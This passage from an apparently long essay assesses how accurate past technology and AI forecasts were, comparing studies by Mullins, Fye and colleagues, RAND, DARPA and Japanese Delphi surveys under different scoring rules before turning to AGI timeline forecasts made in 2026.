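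Automated target recognition is the hardest of the three to score because its performance depends so much on the surroundings. Missiles like Brimstone can pick out a tank in an open field by radar. In Ukraine, a growing number of small drones carry software that locks on to a vehicle the operator has selected, then flies the last few hundred metres alone if jamming cuts the radio link. This software mostly tracks the target, and the operator still has to recognise it. United Nations experts reported that fighters in Libya had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in 2020 that were programmed to attack without a link to an operator, but nobody has established that one of them selected and hit a person by itself.

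Jamming gives armies a reason to adopt weapons that need no operator, but both sides in Ukraine also found a cheaper solution. They connect the drone to its pilot with a thin optical fibre, several kilometres long, that unwinds as the drone flies. Forecast II's planners promoted optical links in 1986 because an enemy can't jam them, but they imagined the links inside aircraft, spacecraft and command centres, with "brilliant" weapons hunting for targets on their own. In Ukraine, the fibre lets a person keep choosing the drone's target.

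## 2002 to 2026: studies that pooled and scored old forecasts

Kott and Perconti's average of 0.76 came from five works that described the armies of a single year. Other researchers have pooled forecasts from many documents, with each study scoring all its forecasts by one rule. Their published success rates range from 14 to 80 per cent. Much of that spread comes from differences in the scoring rules and in the choice of forecasts.

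An early study, Wise's *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (1976), compared predictions Americans made in the decades before the Cold War with what followed. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the particular field was unrelated to it. Predictions about a technology's effects were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. The 1964 RAND panel's forecast of mass unemployment is a later example of an inaccurate forecast of effects.

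### Three hundred forecasts for the Pentagon

In 2011 the Tauri Group, an American consulting firm, scored 300 technology forecasts for the Pentagon official in charge of research and engineering. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues published the results in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013). They tested nine features of the forecasts and found that only two, the method and the time horizon, had a statistically significant effect on accuracy.

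A forecast counted as correct if the predicted event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast horizon on either side of the predicted date, as in Mullins's later study. Kott and Perconti report that 38 to 39 per cent of the forecasts for up to ten years ahead were correct by this rule, but only 14 per cent of the longer ones.

The drop in success is steeper than it looks, because long forecasts are judged against a wider window. Mullins calculated that a blind guess would succeed 7 per cent of the time at five years, 12 per cent at ten and 22 per cent at twenty. Fye and colleagues excluded forecasts of more than twenty years as outliers, so their long forecasts looked 11 to 20 years ahead, where guesses would succeed about 17 per cent of the time on average. These guess rates depend on assumptions that may not suit the Pentagon's sample. Still, the short forecasts beat chance by a wide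 margin, and there is no sign that the long ones beat it.

Fye and colleagues also found that expert surveys produced the most forecasts that eventually came true, while quantitative methods predicted dates most accurately. They concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen. That did not hold in Mullins's sample, where every forecast looked at least ten years ahead. By the time of the check, 19 of 58 expert forecasts (33 per cent) had come true, compared with 52 of 78 (67 per cent) that extended a measured trend.

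Forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than forecasts about other technologies, but Fye and colleagues could not explain why from their data. Albright had found the same for computers and communications, using a different list of forecasts and a different scoring rule, so the pattern is probably real.

### 435 forecasts for Open Philanthropy

Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, ran the larger study for Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know what long-range forecasts deserved attention when it chose causes to fund. Open Philanthropy picked 17 documents, one of which contained no forecasts of its own. The other 16 contained 769 forecasts, of which 761 were specific enough to check. Mullins's team established the outcomes of 435 and set the rest aside for lack of time or evidence. Of those 435 forecasts, 152 (35 per cent) were right.

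The success rate differed a great deal between methods.

| Method | Right | Rate | Where the forecasts came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending a measured trend | 38 of 80 | 48% | UN reports on cities and farming, and a NASA report |
| Judging a trend without a formula | 15 of 37 | 41% | A NASA forecast of space technology, 1976 |
| Mathematical models | 41 of 109 | 38% | Five reports, mostly on population, resources and the economy |
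| Scenarios | 40 of 133 | 30% | Mainly an OECD report, Kahn and Wiener, and an energy study |
| Expert surveys | 10 of 61 | 16% | RAND's 1964 survey, apart from one forecast |

Mullins concluded that trend methods are more accurate than expert opinion. According to a statistical test, a gap as large as the one between measured trends and expert surveys would arise by chance about once in 10,000 times. But the test treated each forecast as independent evidence, and nearly all the expert forecasts came from one survey. A second expert survey might have done much better or much worse. Forecasts that extended a measured trend scored 68 per cent in the NASA report, 43 per cent in the UN report on cities and 20 per cent in the UN report on farming, so accuracy can vary more between documents that use the same method than between methods.

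The methods were also used on different subjects. The UN's statisticians projected the populations of existing cities, while RAND's experts were asked about Moon bases and fusion power, for which nobody had a trend to extend. Extending a trend probably does give more accurate dates where there is something to measure, as the record of memory chips suggests, but the study can't show that it would have done better than RAND's experts on the questions they were given.

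Some forecasts were very easy. When a forecast gave a range of years, Mullins counted any year in the range as right. NASA's forecasters wrote in the mid-1970s that between 1975 and 2000 the American space programme would collect more data than it had in 1974, which counts as one of their successes. A random guess has about a 44 per cent chance of being right with a range that long. An agricultural report from 1983 scored seven out of seven, with forecasts such as an increase in farmers' use of plant growth regulators between 1983 and 2000. Kahn and Wiener's 12 out of 32 includes a forecast that 58 per cent of the world's people would be Asian in 2000, when the share was already 57 or 58 per cent in 1967. Many of those 32 forecasts concern population and work, so the score is weak evidence of how well they forecast their hundred innovations.

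Unlike Fye and colleagues, Mullins found that the success rate did not fall as the horizon lengthened. It was 34 per cent at ten years, 33 per cent at 11 to 20 years and 36 per cent beyond that. But accuracy did fall relative to chance, because a blind guess succeeds 12 per cent of the time at ten years and 32 per cent at thirty. The ten-year forecasts were nearly three times as accurate as guesses, and those for about thirty years were hardly better.

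### Did the experts beat guessing?

Mullins reported that all seven methods in the study were more accurate than an uninformed guess, which would be right 21 per cent of the time. Yet after the team removed three outliers, expert surveys were right 10 times out of 58, or 17 per cent.

The claim rests on a misreading of the test. The team assumed that each method was at least as good as guessing, then checked whether the results were bad enough to reject that assumption. For the experts, a result this bad would happen about 30 per cent of the time even if their true rate were 21 per cent, so the team did not reject it. Failing to prove the experts worse than chance does not show that they were better.

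Testing whether experts beat guessing means assuming that they don't, then working out how often a blind guesser would do at least as well. A guesser with a 21 per cent chance on each forecast would get at least ten of 58 right about four times in five. The same calculation supports Mullins's conclusion for the other large groups. A guesser would do as well as the scenarios, the models or either kind of trend less than one time in a hundred, and as well as the measured trends less than once in a million.

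The study's appendix repeats the test with slightly different counts, 9 right out of 61, and gives a 0.04 probability of scoring that low by guessing. By the usual standard of 0.05, the experts would be significantly worse than guessing, which contradicts the main text. The 0.04 seems to be an error, because it fits a guess rate of about 25 per cent. With the stated rate of 21 per cent, the probability would be about 0.15.

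The 21 per cent success rate for blind guesses is a doubtful benchmark for RAND's forecasts. It is an average over horizons from 1 to 36 years, but at least 21 of RAND's 61 forecasts are for 1984, 20 years ahead, and at least 15 are for 2000, 36 years ahead. Blind guesses succeed 22 per cent of the time at 20 years and 38 per cent at 36 years. If the remaining forecasts are split between the two dates in the same proportion, guesses would be right about 29 per cent of the time, and a guesser would do as badly as RAND only about 4 per cent of the time. But some events on RAND's list, such as a crewed flight past Venus, have never happened, so a guesser who had to date the list would have scored well below 29 per cent. The study does not show whether the experts did better or worse than chance.

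RAND's basic score is slightly uncertain. One table lists 11 successes out of 61, which is 18 per cent, but gives the rate as 16.4 per cent, which would be 10 successes.

### Why late forecasts look early

The 19 expert forecasts that came true were an average of 6.3 years early, which is strange because most of the survey's computing forecasts were late.

The forecasts that the team scored include the sentences in which Gordon and Helmer described the worlds of 1984 and 2000, but not the median dates that the panels gave. Six of these sentences concern automation. The last column of the table gives the year when a system in regular service first matched each forecast's wording.

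| Sentence | Forecast | Mullins's date | Closer reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated teaching machines in general use | 1984 | Not by 2016 | About 2012 |
| Automated libraries that find and reproduce material | 1984 | 1971 | 1997 |
| Translating machines that help worldwide communication | 1984 | 2009 | 2009 |
| Automation of some types of management decision | 1984 | Not by 2015 | About 1985 |
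| Sophisticated, high-IQ machines | 2000 | Not by 2018 | 2023–26 |
| A universal language from automated communication | 2000 | Not by 2018 | Not yet |

None of the six forecasts was right by Mullins's rule, and only the one about libraries affected the average error. The team counted it as coming true 13 years early because they accepted shared library catalogues, which could find a book but not reproduce it. The average left out four forecasts that had not come true when the team checked. It also left out the translation forecast, which the team counted as true because Google Translate covered more than 40 languages by 2009. That forecast came true 25 years late, and the team removed every forecast with an error of more than 23 years.

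The team took "some types" of management decision to mean decisions made by senior managers, which is a stricter test than the wording requires. By the mid-1980s, American Airlines was using software to decide how many seats to sell at each fare. When the predictions are read closer to their wording, this one came true almost on time, and the typical automation prediction was about 25 years late.

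Rescoring the list in 2026 would not correct the average unless the outlier cut-off also changed. Teaching machines would now have an arrival date, but they would be 28 years late and would be dropped as an outlier, like translation.

Many of the events that happened earlier than forecast have nothing to do with computers. Helicopters gave ground forces "rapid mobility" in Vietnam in 1965, 19 years early, and a satellite network covered the globe by 1969, 15 years early. Two of the 19 events happened before the survey began. France registered lithium, a mood-stabilizing drug, in 1961, and the US Army received a very small nuclear weapon the same year. Each counts as 23 years early. The checkers suspected that they had misunderstood such forecasts, because experts don't usually predict things that already exist. Without these two events, the average falls from 6.3 to 4.3 years early.

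Fye and colleagues and Mullins both reported that forecasters are as likely to expect events too late as too early, but in Mullins's analysis this applies only to the 236 forecasts that came true. The other 187 had no timing error to measure, although nearly all their dates had passed. If half of the 236 events came earlier than forecast, only about 28 per cent of all 423 forecasts were too cautious. Most of the rest were too optimistic about the date or wrong in some other way, for example because a population never reached the size forecast.

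### Seventy per cent in Japan, or ten

The Japanese government has surveyed experts about science and technology roughly every five years since the early 1970s, asking about developments up to 30 years ahead. This is the longest series of Delphi surveys whose organisers have checked the results. *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) reports that the ninth survey, in 2009–10, reviewed the topics of the first five, from 1970 to 1991. About 70 per cent of those topics had come true at least in part.

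Far fewer topics had fully come true. About twenty years after each survey, the share was 28 per cent for the first survey, 21 for the second, 20 for the third, 16 for the fourth and 10 for the fifth. Between 36 and 63 per cent had partly come true. The share that fully came true may have fallen because the panels became more ambitious, or because Japan in 1970 could still predict its own future by looking at what richer countries already had. These shares don't measure how accurate the forecast dates were, because a topic forecast for 25 years ahead could be on schedule and still be incomplete after twenty.

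More rounds of questions would probably not have made the dates much more accurate. Yokoo and Koshiba, in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, studied a later Japanese survey whose organisers showed experts the results and asked them again. The median date moved for about a fifth of the topics, usually to a date two or three years later. For about half of the topics, the answers narrowed to a span of about five years. Later dates would help correct a panel that is too optimistic, but a shift of two or three years is small compared with the errors in the 1964 survey.

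### One forecast under four rules

RAND forecast in 1964 that automated translators would arrive in 1972. The accuracy of that forecast depends heavily on the rule for deciding when a technology has arrived. The arrival date could be 1969, when the Air Force began to use SYSTRAN, or 2009, the date Mullins's team chose for a similar forecast about 1984.

| Rule | If SYSTRAN counts (1969) | If only Google Translate counts (2009) |
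|---|---|---|
| A working system exists by 1972 | Right | Wrong |
| Within 30% of the horizon (mid-1969 to mid-1974) | Wrong, just too early | Wrong, 37 years late |
| At least partly true twenty years after the survey | Right | Right |
| Fully true twenty years after the survey | Right | Wrong |

Kott and Perconti used a rule like the first, the consultants used the second, and the last two come from the Japanese reviewers' categories. The forecast is right in four cells and wrong in four. SYSTRAN misses the success window by a few months, so dating its first use to 1970 would make the forecast a success. The delay ratio is 0.6 for SYSTRAN and 5.6 for Google Translate.

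The score for a whole list of forecasts also depends on the scoring rule. RAND's automation panel made 16 forecasts that are clear enough to date. At most three (19 per cent) came true by their median date, and at most six (38 per cent) came true within 30 per cent of the forecast horizon. Eleven (69 per cent) had come true by 2026.

Scoring rules also differ in how much they help a guesser. On Mullins's assumptions about guessing, a 33-year forecast has a 35 per cent chance of success if the event must fall within the window, but 56 per cent if it can happen at any time before the deadline. A guesser has even odds on forecasts that can only be true or false. Kott and Perconti describe a study by Parente and Anderson-Parente (2011) that checked 18 scenarios for mental health care written in 1981. The original forecasters had expected nine to happen and nine not to, and 13 of the 18 judgements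 (72 per cent) were right. Someone tossing a coin would get at least 13 right about one time in twenty.

Differences in the technologies covered and the scoring rules can explain most of the gap between 14 and 80 per cent, without assuming that some forecasters were much wiser than others. The 14 per cent figure covers all kinds of technology and counts only forecasts whose dates were close to right. Albright's 80 per cent covers only computers and communications, and counts a forecast as correct if a panel of judges thought it good and the technology arrived at any time in a 33-year period. Kott and Perconti's rule was similarly lenient. Halal (2013), also cited by Kott and Perconti, reported average errors of only one to three years on forecasts ten years ahead. Those forecasts gave the year when 30 per cent of potential users in industrialised countries would have adopted a technology,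 and a technology ten years from such wide use usually exists already.

The studies therefore answer different questions. The results that required a date are the most relevant to predicting when a machine will first be able to do something new, and those results are low.

| Study | Forecasts and horizon | Rule | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | American predictions made in 1890–1940 | Came true, or was on the way, by the 1970s | Under 50% |
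| Fye and colleagues | Technology, up to 10 years | Within 30% of the horizon | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology, 11–20 years | Within 30% of the horizon | 14% |
| Mullins | All subjects, 10 years or more | Within 30% of the horizon, or inside a stated range | 35% |
| Mullins | RAND's 1964 survey, mostly 20 and 36 years | Same | 18% |
| Mullins | Kahn and Wiener, mostly 33 years | Same | 38% |
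| Mullins | NASA's 1976 forecast, up to 25 years | Same | 41% |
| Albright | Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations, 33 years | Judges' average rating, any date to 2000 | About 45%; computers and communications 80% |
| Lyons and colleagues | The Army's STAR 21, 15–30 years | Army scientists judged it about right | 33% |
| Kott and Perconti | Ground warfare, 20–29 years | Finished system anywhere by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |
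| Parente and Anderson-Parente | Mental health care, 30 years | Happened or not, as forecast | 72% |
| *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* | Japanese surveys, up to 30 years | Fully true after about 20 years | 10–28% |
| *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* | Same | At least partly true by 2009–10 | About 70% |

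## Which errors recur

People who study old forecasts have suggested several habits that led to failures, such as trusting demonstrations too much or promising results to please a sponsor. The table applies three of these explanations to nine of the forecasts described so far, and its entries are judgements. It leaves out forecasts that dealt only with hardware, and the forecast by the 1966 committee on machine translation, which erred towards caution.

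| Forecast | Put perception, language or judgement too early? | Too sure of the date? | Reason to promise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force group that Licklider cited, about 1960 | Yes | No, it gave an earliest date | Unknown |
| RAND's automation panel, 1964 | Yes | Yes | Little |
| Simon, 1965 | Yes | Yes | Some |
| Kahn and Wiener, 1967 | Yes | Yes | Little |
| Westmoreland, 1969 | Yes | Yes | Strong |
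| DARPA, 1983 | Yes, except speech in quiet rooms | Yes, beyond about four years | Strong |
| Forecast II, 1986 | Cockpits yes, robots no | For cockpits | Strong |
| STAR 21, 1992 | Yes | No stated confidence | Some |
| Five works about 2020, 1991–2000 | Mostly no | Varied | Varied |

Seven of the nine forecasts predicted machine perception, language or judgement too early, which was the most consistent error. Forecast II avoided it for robots by leaving the thinking to a human operator. The forecast for 2020 mostly avoided it because much of the equipment it described already existed as prototypes.

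### Why seeing is harder than calculating

Forecasters did much better on the speed and cost of computers, and they usually erred on the cautious side. Turn expected at least a tenfold gain over a decade in which memory improved 64-fold. The economist John Kay reviewed the Hudson Institute's forecasts in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998). He wrote that someone who projected past trends from 1966 would have greatly overestimated change in materials, transport, medicines and daily life, as the institute did, and underestimated it in only one large area. He suggested that the extraordinary progress of electronics had misled people about how fast everything else was changing.

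In *The Universal Robot*, written in 1991, the Carnegie Mellon roboticist Hans Moravec explained why faster computers did not bring the abilities that forecasters expected. He wrote that the average computer was about a million times better than a person at arithmetic, roughly equal in narrow kinds of reasoning such as chess and proving theorems, and a million times worse at perception, movement and common sense. A medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle, because it had no model of people, diseases or bicycles.

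The effort a person feels is a poor guide to how much computing a task needs. An observer who sees a machine do something people find hard, such as a proof in logic, naturally but mistakenly supposes that it will soon manage what a child can do. Moravec gave the reason in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*. People see and move easily because their brains are very well equipped for it, but they do arithmetic badly, using tens of billions of neurons to process about one digit a second. If a surgeon could rewire the brain into 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second, it would do a trillion a second, a million times as many as an early computer.

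Early AI researchers made this assumption about chess. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, they believed that explaining great chess playing would mean reaching the core of human intelligence. Computer victory at chess took nearly four times as long as Simon and Newell had forecast, and when Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, it could only play chess.

RAND's automation panel also failed to tell hard tasks from easy ones. It forecast both automated legal searches and grammatical translation for 1974 to 1979, but they arrived about 43 years apart. According to Gordon and Helmer, more of the panel's median dates fell in 1975 to 1984 than in any other decade, and the typical forecast was for 20 years ahead. The experts may have said "about twenty years" for almost anything that seemed possible but that nobody yet knew how to do.

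A better guide was available by 1961, when Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, agreed in a panel discussion with John Pierce of Bell Labs that long calculations were easy for computers, while pattern recognition, judgement and insight were unusually difficult. Shannon thought that recognising patterns or translating languages might require a new type of computer, in which no single component had an easily described function. The neural networks that eventually did both fit this description fairly well.

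Faster hardware helped automation, but it was not enough to match human abilities. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalled that robots ran on about a million instructions a second until 1990. By the mid-1990s they had 100 million and began to drive long distances. He had also estimated in the 1980s that a computer as powerful as the brain would need 10 trillion operations a second and would cost $10,000 by about 2020 or 2030. By the end of 2013, two graphics cards costing about $1,400 together reached that speed. The hardware arrived years earlier than he had estimated, but no computer in 2013 could hold an open-ended conversation or tidy a room.

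### From demonstration to routine use

Another habit was to see any simple program that worked as an early version of a useful thinking machine. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus described this habit in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for RAND. He found that researchers in game playing, translation and problem solving had early success with simple tasks and then met unexpected difficulties. Muehlhauser expected little from the report, but concluded that Dreyfus had been largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. By 1982 a writer in *Fortune* was calling the habit the "first-step fallacy".

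Driverless cars are one example. A minivan crossed the United States in 1995 needing help with steering for only 52 miles, but the public could not hail a taxi with nobody at the wheel until 2020, in Phoenix. American drivers go roughly half a million miles between police-recorded crashes, so a car that needs help for 52 miles in one trip is still far from replacing them.

Westmoreland's battlefield sensors took longer. In his 1969 speech, Westmoreland said the Army had proved the devices workable in tests and begun field experiments in mid-1968. He anticipated the objection that infantry still bore the brunt of the fighting in Vietnam, and answered it with the history of the tank and the helicopter. If drones over Ukraine in 2022 count as the first continuous surveillance of a whole front, that surveillance came 54 years after the field experiments began.

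Demonstrations can overstate how reliable a technology will be in the field, because the people who stage them choose the route, the weather and the day. DARPA's land vehicle completed about three-quarters of its cross-country runs, which was remarkable for 1988, but at that rate an army that sent out 100 such vehicles would have had to recover about 25 of them.

Forecasts often proved right when a working example already existed. Many of the computing technologies that Kahn and Wiener predicted correctly existed in some form when they wrote. DARPA's troop-scheduling program was in use within months, partly because a planner could check its output before acting on it. Forecasters went wrong mainly when a machine still had to be made to work unsupervised in conditions its builders had not chosen.

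### Too sure of the date

Only a few forecasters gave enough detail to show how confident they were. At least half of the developments that RAND's experts forecast had not happened by the date when a typical panellist was 90 per cent sure they would have. Kahn and Wiener expected 90 to 95 per cent of the forecasts on one list to come true, but only about 45 per cent did.

I. J. Good, a British mathematician and wartime codebreaker, is a third case. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", if anyone built one within a century. That put it between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he named 1978 as the date for a machine that could design better machines. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years. His central estimates were 20, 16 and then 24 years away, so overall the predicted date moved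 later about as fast as time passed. Nothing close to such a machine existed by 2004, the end of his last range.

In 1977 John McCarthy, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory, said that success needed conceptual breakthroughs and would take "five to 500 years". That range avoided overconfidence but was too wide to be of much use to planners.

### Reasons to promise

Patrick Winston, who directed MIT's AI laboratory, admitted in 1982 that researchers had become "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration" when funding was hard to get. DARPA's target dates were also meant to help secure funding. According to Good Science Project, goals such as sending an unmanned vehicle across a minefield made the programme concrete for its funders and military customers.

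Yet people with little to gain made the same errors. No budget depended on the dates RAND's panellists gave, but the typical automation item still took about twice as long as they expected, or longer. Good was not running an AI laboratory when he made his forecasts. Wise checked predictions that Americans made before 1940, when military research budgets were small. Fewer than half came true, although the study does not show how many were too optimistic.

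DARPA's programme is a better test of whether incentives caused the errors, because its managers had the same reason to promise results in speech recognition as in vision. The goals for speech in quiet rooms were nearly right, while those for autonomous vehicles were off by a decade or more. Incentives can't explain that difference, but they probably explain some of the plan's confident wording and why it had dates at all.

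Sponsors did not always favour optimistic forecasts. RAND published Dreyfus's attack on AI about fifteen months after its own optimistic survey. The Defense Department and the CIA were funding machine translation when they sought the advice that led to the sceptical 1966 report.

### Swings towards pessimism

Some histories describe AI as alternating between hype and despair, an account that fits the funding better than it fits the forecasts. The British government used a critical 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill to justify ending support for AI research at all but two universities. In the United States, funding for neural network research had already shrunk to almost nothing after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book in 1969 that proved the limits of simple networks.

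Forecasters mostly responded by no longer making predictions. A collection of published predictions that Muehlhauser examined contains only three about human-level machines from between 1971 and 1992. Two were by Moravec and one was by another AI scientist, and all three were based on trends in computing power. Muehlhauser knows of no expert survey on the question between Michie's 1972 survey and 2005.

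The pessimistic forecasts were not especially bad. In Michie's survey, 27 per cent of the researchers expected human-level machines within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent after more than 50 years, that is, after 2022. The last group was closer to the truth than those who chose 20 years. Wise also found that predictions of no change were about as accurate as predictions of change.

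Kott and Perconti scored five forecasts that something would not happen by 2020, all from O'Hanlon. He did well on heavy equipment. He was right that electromagnetic guns would not be available on vehicles or aircraft, and largely right that tanks would be no lighter and that no army would have battery-driven combat vehicles. His forecast about lasers is arguable, since the US Army had put experimental ones on vehicles. His clear mistake was about information. He expected networks to lack the capacity to distribute pictures on the battlefield, but by 2020 soldiers were watching live video from drones.

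The 1980s boom also shows that people forget past failures. DARPA published its plan ten years after Lighthill's report. At a 1984 conference, Drew McDermott and other senior AI scientists warned younger colleagues that excessive expectations could lead to an "AI winter", which came despite the warning.

### What the forecasters left out

Shannon wrote in 1963 that people who extend past trends predict faster trains and overlook aeroplanes. The table shows how forecasters treated four technologies that later became very important.

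| Technology | Who came close | Who left it out | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | Kahn and Wiener, with home computers | RAND's panel, from its final chart; STAR 21 | Hobbyists and small companies, using some ideas from ARPA-funded laboratories |
| Internet as a mass medium | RAND, with a central data store; Kahn and Wiener, with cheap worldwide communication | STAR 21; DARPA in 1983, which treated networks as a working tool | ARPA's network, then the web, from the European physics laboratory CERN |
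| Mobile phone | Kahn and Wiener, with pocket phones | RAND's panel, from its final chart; STAR 21 | Telephone and radio companies |
| Machine learning from large data sets | RAND, with computers that had "motivation by education" | All five sources on warfare in 2020; DARPA in 1983, apart from one word | Military and civilian research, then data and chips from consumer markets |

Military forecasters may have said nothing about mobile phones partly because civilians developed them. But civilian companies can also fail to foresee their own successes. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, by the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, notes that wireless telephony sometimes surprised even its inventors and promoters. By the time STAR 21 appeared in 1992, about ten million Americans had mobile phones and most large offices had personal computers, so the committees only had to recognize that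 these existing machines would spread to soldiers.

The civilian explanation fits the internet worst, because ARPA built its forerunner, the ARPANET. The agency began the network in 1969 so that researchers could use one another's computers. By 1973, according to a study for ARPA, email made up about three-quarters of the traffic, which the network's planners had not expected. But Licklider and Robert Taylor, who had both run ARPA's computing office, had already written in 1968 that people would soon communicate better through computers than face to face.

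DARPA's planners were using a computer network every day in 1983, but they made no dated forecast of how networks would spread. They wrote that they would coordinate their new programme through "existing computer tools such as electronic networks and message systems", and that participants would be able to see its schedule remotely. They set aside $16 million of the first year's $50 million for infrastructure, which included networks. They expected large benefits for the civilian economy to come from machine intelligence rather than from the network, but twelve years later millions of people were using the web.

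Others close to the military did treat networks as a subject in their own right. Around 1970 the White House science office hired MITRE, a non-profit company that designed command systems for the Air Force, to assess the effects of car emission controls, industrial enzymes, sea farming and water pollution control. MITRE's *A Technology Assessment Methodology* (1971) includes a fifth study, on computer and communications networks, which MITRE chose and funded itself.

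Official forecasters listed what their sponsor might have to develop, which explains their errors better than civilian origin does. DARPA had already developed the network, so it was no longer a goal, and no one had budgeted for its use by the public. The planners of 1964 had similarly left computers to industry. Wise's finding that people predict the effects of a technology less accurately than the technology itself also fits this explanation. But RAND's panel and Kahn and Wiener, who had no such restriction, foresaw many of the internet's uses without foreseeing that one network would carry them all. They too imagined a separate system for each purpose, with a link from shops to banks, a machine to print newspapers at home, and a central store of data.

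The military also funded early machine learning. In the late 1950s the US Navy paid for one of the first neural networks, the perceptron. In 1983 DARPA backed expert systems, and its planners mentioned learning only once in their summary, in a list between "planning and reasoning" and "navigation". Yet the Carnegie Mellon speech recogniser that met its goal early estimated its statistics from thousands of recorded sentences. DARPA was funding learning from data, but its planners did not recognise that this approach would spread.

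Forecasters could hardly have foreseen how far neural networks would spread. The networks that succeeded after 2012 needed chips developed for video games and enormous numbers of pictures, and later text, that the public had put on the web. A forecaster who did not anticipate the internet as a mass medium would not have anticipated this data either. Shannon was about right in 1963, when he called research on imitating nerve cells important in the long run but expected nothing spectacular for a decade or two.

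### How much of the pattern is hindsight?

Some of the evidence for these errors comes from quotations remembered because they sound foolish. In 1970 *Life* magazine reported that Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. The reporter also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that the robot Shakey could explore the Moon for months without instructions, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. But Minsky had made a less extreme, still optimistic prediction in 1967, when he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

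Selection can also make forecasters look more accurate than they were. In 2014, the press widely praised the predictions Isaac Asimov had made for that year in 1964, but Kott and Perconti know of nobody who has scored them as a set. Asimov also answered RAND's questionnaires in 1964, and a later study found that only about one in six of that survey's forecasts were right.

Collections of AI forecasts have a similar weakness. Muehlhauser found that about 70 per cent of the 65 predictions in the best-known collection came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Most early papers on AI contain no predicted dates. Researchers who doubted that progress would be fast had less reason to write about it, so the published forecasts may have been more optimistic than the field as a whole.

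Agencies can limit even their official histories. DARPA commissioned Roland and Shiman's history of its 1983 programme, then withdrew its support before they had finished. The new head of its computing office feared that a favourable history would look like a whitewash and that critics would use an unfavourable one against the agency. The historians never got full access to DARPA's records and found many of the documents in former employees' garages, attics and basements.

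RAND's chart, Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations and DARPA's timetable are complete lists that the forecasters fixed in advance, which is the best protection against hindsight. In all three, the forecasts were too early for machines that see, use language or make decisions, so this error doesn't depend on anyone's choice of quotations. Neither does the overconfidence of RAND's experts or of Kahn and Wiener. The evidence about demonstrations is weaker, since driverless cars and battlefield sensors are well-known cases because they took so long.

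Hindsight distorts our judgment of omissions more than of other errors. It is easy now to name four technologies that changed the world, but a panel in 1964 would have had to pick them out of thousands of possibilities. A fairer test is whether the forecasters had already encountered the idea. RAND's panel had, since someone had proposed both a pocket computer and a personal telephone number, and so had DARPA's planners, who used electronic mail to run their programme.

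## What the record implies for forecasts of transformative AI

### Present forecasts

Forecasts of advanced AI made in 2026 differ by more than twenty years. In spring, a large expert panel gave 2050 as its median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do nearly all paid mental work. In November, a smaller group of forecasters, who have long expected fast progress, wrote that AI companies would probably be able to do without human researchers in 2027.

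The experts belong to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute set up in June 2025. Its 339 members include highly cited AI scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy researchers (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The institute also surveys members of the public and "superforecasters", people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting contests, mostly about world politics.

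Members of RAND's 1964 panel often disagreed because the questions were vague. The Forecasting Research Institute defined its question more carefully in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Panellists forecast when more than half of them would agree that a qualifying AI system exists. The system must be commercially available and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks. Running it may cost no more than five times as much as the human labour.

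AI researchers have answered similar questions in large surveys. In 2023, their median date for "high-level machine intelligence" was 2047, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods. The term means unaided machines that can do every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, has AI take over AI research during 2027. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, by project members Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive. It defined this as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. It also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate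 all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

| Forecasters | Date of forecast | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | April–May 2026 | AGI, non-physical work only | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
| Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same | 2047, on the same condition |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 |
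| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines able to do every occupation | 2116 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 |

The two middle dates came from the same survey. A machine that can do every task could presumably do every occupation, yet the answers are 69 years apart. When RAND's organisers clarified what "comprehend" meant, their panel's date for a high-IQ machine moved by only five years. A single date from such a survey therefore reflects the wording of one question as well as the experts' beliefs.

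The panel's median date of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives this century, which the median expert thought 80 per cent likely. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore 40 per cent (0.8 × 0.5), and the chance by 2065, the experts' upper quartile, is 60 per cent (0.8 × 0.75). The overall chance reaches 50 per cent in about 2057.

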